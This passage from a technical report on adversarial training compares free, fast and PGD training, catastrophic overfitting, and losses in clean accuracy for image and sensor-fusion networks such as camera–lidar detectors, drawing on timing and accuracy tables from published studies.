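| free, $m=8$ | 85.96 | 46.82 | 785 |
| free, $m=10$ | 83.94 | 46.31 | 785 |
| seven-step PGD | 87.25 | 45.84 | 5,418 |

Free training matched the robustness of PGD training in about a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower for $m=8$. Some of that drop may come from repeating batches, because ordinary training also loses accuracy when it repeats each batch many times.

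Free training suits joint training well, since one backward pass gives the gradients for all sources. Alternating training would need a separate perturbation for each source. Worst-source training cannot be free in the same sense, because it has to run all $k$ separately attacked versions of a batch to compare them. Tu and colleagues used only part of the idea for their 3D detector. They update the mesh five times for each weight update, so each weight update takes six passes. Free training is still used for ordinary image classifiers, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

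### "Fast" training: one step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that a one-step attack can be enough for adversarial training if it starts from a random point. For each batch, the program draws a random perturbation within the budget, computes one gradient there, takes a step of 1.25 times the budget, clips the result and updates the weights, using two passes in total. Without the random start, the trained network had no robustness to PGD.

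They also shortened training with two general techniques: lower-precision arithmetic, and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a small number of epochs. The table shows how long each method took to reach 45 percent accuracy under PGD on CIFAR10 when all of them used these techniques:

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| seven-step PGD | 104.94 | 10 | 17.5 |
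| free, $m=8$ | 13.08 | 80 | 17.4 |
| fast | 25.36 | 15 | 6.3 |

The times per epoch almost exactly match the 8 to 1 to 2 ratio expected from the pass counts. The total times don't follow this ratio because free training needed eight times as many epochs as PGD training. A schedule that uses little compute per update may therefore save none overall if it needs more updates. This could also happen with alternating training when one source is much weaker than the rest. When Wong and colleagues trained for longer, PGD reached 50.7 percent in 69 minutes and fast training reached 46.1 percent in 12 minutes, so the stronger attack still had an advantage.

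An attack can also start from an earlier perturbation instead of a random one. Zhao and colleagues describe two versions, one that reuses the perturbation from the previous batch and one that reuses the same example's perturbation from the previous epoch. Wong and colleagues got 42.4 percent accuracy under PGD when starting from the previous batch's perturbation, and 44.0 percent from a random start with the same step size. They suspect that any non-zero start helps, since a perturbation made for one batch of images has little to do with the next batch. The previous-epoch version must store a perturbation for every training example. In a fusion network, it would need one for each source of every example, and under alternating training with three sources, each perturbation would be about three epochs old when reused.

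### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly through *catastrophic overfitting*. Accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises and may exceed clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues caused this failure by increasing the step size from 1.25 to 2 times the budget. Accuracy under PGD fell from 46.1 percent to zero, while clean accuracy rose from 83.8 to 86.1 percent, so choosing between the two networks by clean accuracy alone would have favored the one that failed.

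Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SORA* that this happens because a one-step attack with a fixed step always lands at about the same distance from the clean input. The network can therefore learn to answer correctly at that distance without becoming robust to smaller changes. A network they trained with a budget of 8/255 did well against one-step attacks of size 6/255 but badly against those of size 2/255, although the smaller attack should be easier to withstand.

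The simplest way to detect the failure is to run PGD on a small batch periodically, as Wong and colleagues do, and stop training when accuracy collapses. In a fusion network, the check should cover each source separately, because the network might overfit to one-step attacks on the camera but not to those on the lidar. With three sources and ten steps, one check takes 30 passes. Running it every 500 updates of one-step alternating training adds 3 percent to the training compute.

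Teymourian and colleagues' own indicator needs no extra passes. It is the cosine similarity between the input gradient at the random start and the input gradient at the attacked point:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(f(x'),y),\; \nabla_x L(f(x'+\delta),y)\big).$$

Training already computes the first gradient for the attack and the second in the backward pass that updates the weights. If the loss surface is nearly flat, the two gradients point the same way. In one run, their similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the one-step and PGD accuracies visibly separated. SORA uses a related measure to adjust the attack step size during training.

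A random start doesn't always prevent the failure. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, an improved random-start method kept only 1.9 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA kept 35.5 percent. The original studies are hard to compare because they used different networks, schedules and data. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares more than twenty fast methods using the same networks and training settings, without extra data.

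Wang and colleagues trained their camera–lidar detectors with Wong and colleagues' recipe, so this failure is a plausible cause of the early-fusion detector's poor results after image training. The failure can accompany a large loss of clean accuracy like the detector's, although Teymourian and colleagues write that it leaves clean accuracy intact. On PathMNIST, their network with plain one-step training had 0.4 percent accuracy under attack and only 36.5 percent on clean images, compared with 84.9 percent for SORA. Wang and colleagues also tried a longer, conventional schedule, but this does not rule out the failure, because Wong and colleagues found that the schedule and the number of epochs can trigger it.

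Catastrophic overfitting is less of a danger for *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, which also relies on one-step training. Its authors kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on validation data, which works like Wong and colleagues' early stopping. On CMU-MOSEI, the network with plain random-start training scored 57.7 percent under the one-step attack and 55.8 percent under PGD, and catastrophic overfitting would produce a larger gap. The authors call the extra training time for their gradient penalty negligible, but the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which normally takes noticeably more computation than a single backward pass.

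### Why clean accuracy falls

A common explanation, given in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019), is that some of the features that make a network accurate are not robust. Suppose an image has one strong feature whose value, $+1$ or $-1$, indicates the right class 90 percent of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.05 in the direction of the right class and random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An ordinary network will use this average and classify nearly every image correctly.

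An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can move the average from 0.05 to $-0.05$, which makes the network almost always wrong. The same attacker can't flip the strong feature. A robust network therefore has to rely on the strong feature, which limits it to 90 percent accuracy even on clean images.

The argument is weaker for single-source attacks. Suppose three sources each contain 10,000 such weak features, and the network takes a majority vote among the three averages. An attacker who controls one source can reverse one vote, but the other two are still right, so the network keeps nearly perfect accuracy on clean data and under any single-source attack. With only two sources, the attacker could tie the vote, and the network would again need the strong feature. This example, constructed for this report, fits Yang and colleagues' finding that a network with three sources can gain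 a lot of robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. The example assumes that the sources carry the same information, which was only partly true of their kitchen videos.

### Do more data and larger networks remove the trade-off?

Another explanation for the trade-off is that networks lack the data to learn features that are both robust and accurate. Zhao and colleagues name this as one cause and describe two remedies: collecting more unlabelled images and generating new ones with diffusion models.

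*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much of the trade-off remains by comparing 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, published up to 2024, with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For attacks bounded in the maximum norm, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR10, 17.5 on CIFAR100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. For small Euclidean attacks on CIFAR10, it was 3.5 points. Only two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. Many of the CIFAR comparisons use a similar design instead of the same one, and with exact matches alone the loss on CIFAR100 falls to 14.0 points. The ImageNet baselines use an older training recipe, so a comparison with current ordinary training could show a larger loss.

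The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over the years. The ten most robust CIFAR10 classifiers average 93.7 percent on clean images, compared with 87.5 percent for all 98 in that category, so better training can evidently improve both robustness and clean accuracy. But those ten are still 5.9 points below the best ordinary network, and the gap for the top ten on ImageNet is 13.1 points.

Increasing model size may improve robustness more than adding training data. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models and found that ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2 percent on average, while a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4 percent. This is only indirect evidence about the trade-off, because the attacks were random perturbations, masks and style changes, not gradient attacks, and most of the models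 had no adversarial training.

### Losses in the fusion studies

The table shows one result from each study, in percent or percentage points. If a study has several versions of its defence, the row shows one that did well under attack.

| Study | Clean score | Training attack | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghosh | KITTI cars, moderate | heavy noise, worst source | 72.7 | 67.1 | −5.6 |
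| Wang and colleagues | KITTI, early fusion | both sensors, inside car boxes | 47.8 | 44.6 | −3.2 |
| Tu and colleagues | XENITH vehicles | one mesh on car roofs | 84.6 | 84.0 | −0.7 |
| Yang, Lin and colleagues | KITTI cars, moderate | each source in turn, fusion layers only | 93.5 | 90.6 | −2.9 |
| Yang, Wei and colleagues | Kinetics-Sounds | adversarial training without balancing | 64.3 | 65.6 | +1.3 |
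| VARMAT | CMU-MOSEI | weak attack on features, plus penalty | 77.9 | 79.2 | +1.2 |
| Gan and colleagues | VQA, small model | tiny changes to embeddings | 72.9 | 73.7 | +0.8 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 13 image datasets | every pixel, 4/255 | 73.1 | 61.1 | −12.0 |

The rows cannot be used to rank the methods, because the tasks, scores and attack budgets differ. A loss of 3 points in average precision is not equivalent to a loss of 3 points in accuracy, and a method can avoid any loss by training on attacks too weak to matter. VILLA's embedding perturbations, for instance, mainly reduce ordinary overfitting. The comparison also depends on which result is listed for each method. Wang and colleagues' early-fusion detector lost 3.2 points here but 16.1 on Waymo after training on whole-image attacks.

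Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. Yang and colleagues used the same attack budget throughout their KITTI experiments, and clean average precision for cars fell by 2.9 points with the odd-one-out method, 4.1 with gating and 22.1 with the latent ensemble layer.

Whether a loss in clean accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Under image attacks, Yang and colleagues' method raised average precision for cars from 14.3 to 85.1 percent. If average precision is treated as a simple average over scenes, the defended detector does better overall once about 4 percent of scenes contain such an attack. The latent ensemble did worse than the undefended detector both on clean scenes and under image attacks, so it does worse overall however often image attacks occur.
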